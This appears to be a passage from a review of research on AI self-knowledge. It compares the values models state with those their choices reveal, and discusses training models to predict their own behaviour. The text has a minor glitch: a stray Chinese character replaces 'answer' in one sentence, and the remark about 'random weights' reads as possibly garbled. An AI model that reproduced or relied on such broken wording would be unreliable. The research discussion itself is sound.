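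Other researchers compare the values that a model states with those its choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) takes a model's stated preferences from its answers to general questions and its revealed preferences from its decisions in concrete scenarios. The size of the gap depends partly on how the questions are asked. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that stated values correlate much better with forced choices if models can答 "no preference" when asked about their values, because this filters out weak preferences. But if models can also decline to choose in the concrete scenarios, many keep answering "depends", and the correlation falls to around zero or below. A low correlation then doesn't prove that a model misdescribes its values, since its choices may have revealed hardly any.

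A model's choices in scenarios also have no consequences for it, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. All 20 had similar preferences among questions and among work tasks. When models are this similar, a model could describe itself fairly accurately just from knowing what AI models generally prefer. Random weights make a better test because an accurate self-description is evidence of self-knowledge only where the model differs from the others.

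A model might also learn about itself from a record of its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, which suggests that they had some information about themselves that wasn't in the data. When Blandfort and Pawar tried similar training, the models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the record, but not other kinds. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their new descriptions of themselves partly fitted how they had behaved before it.
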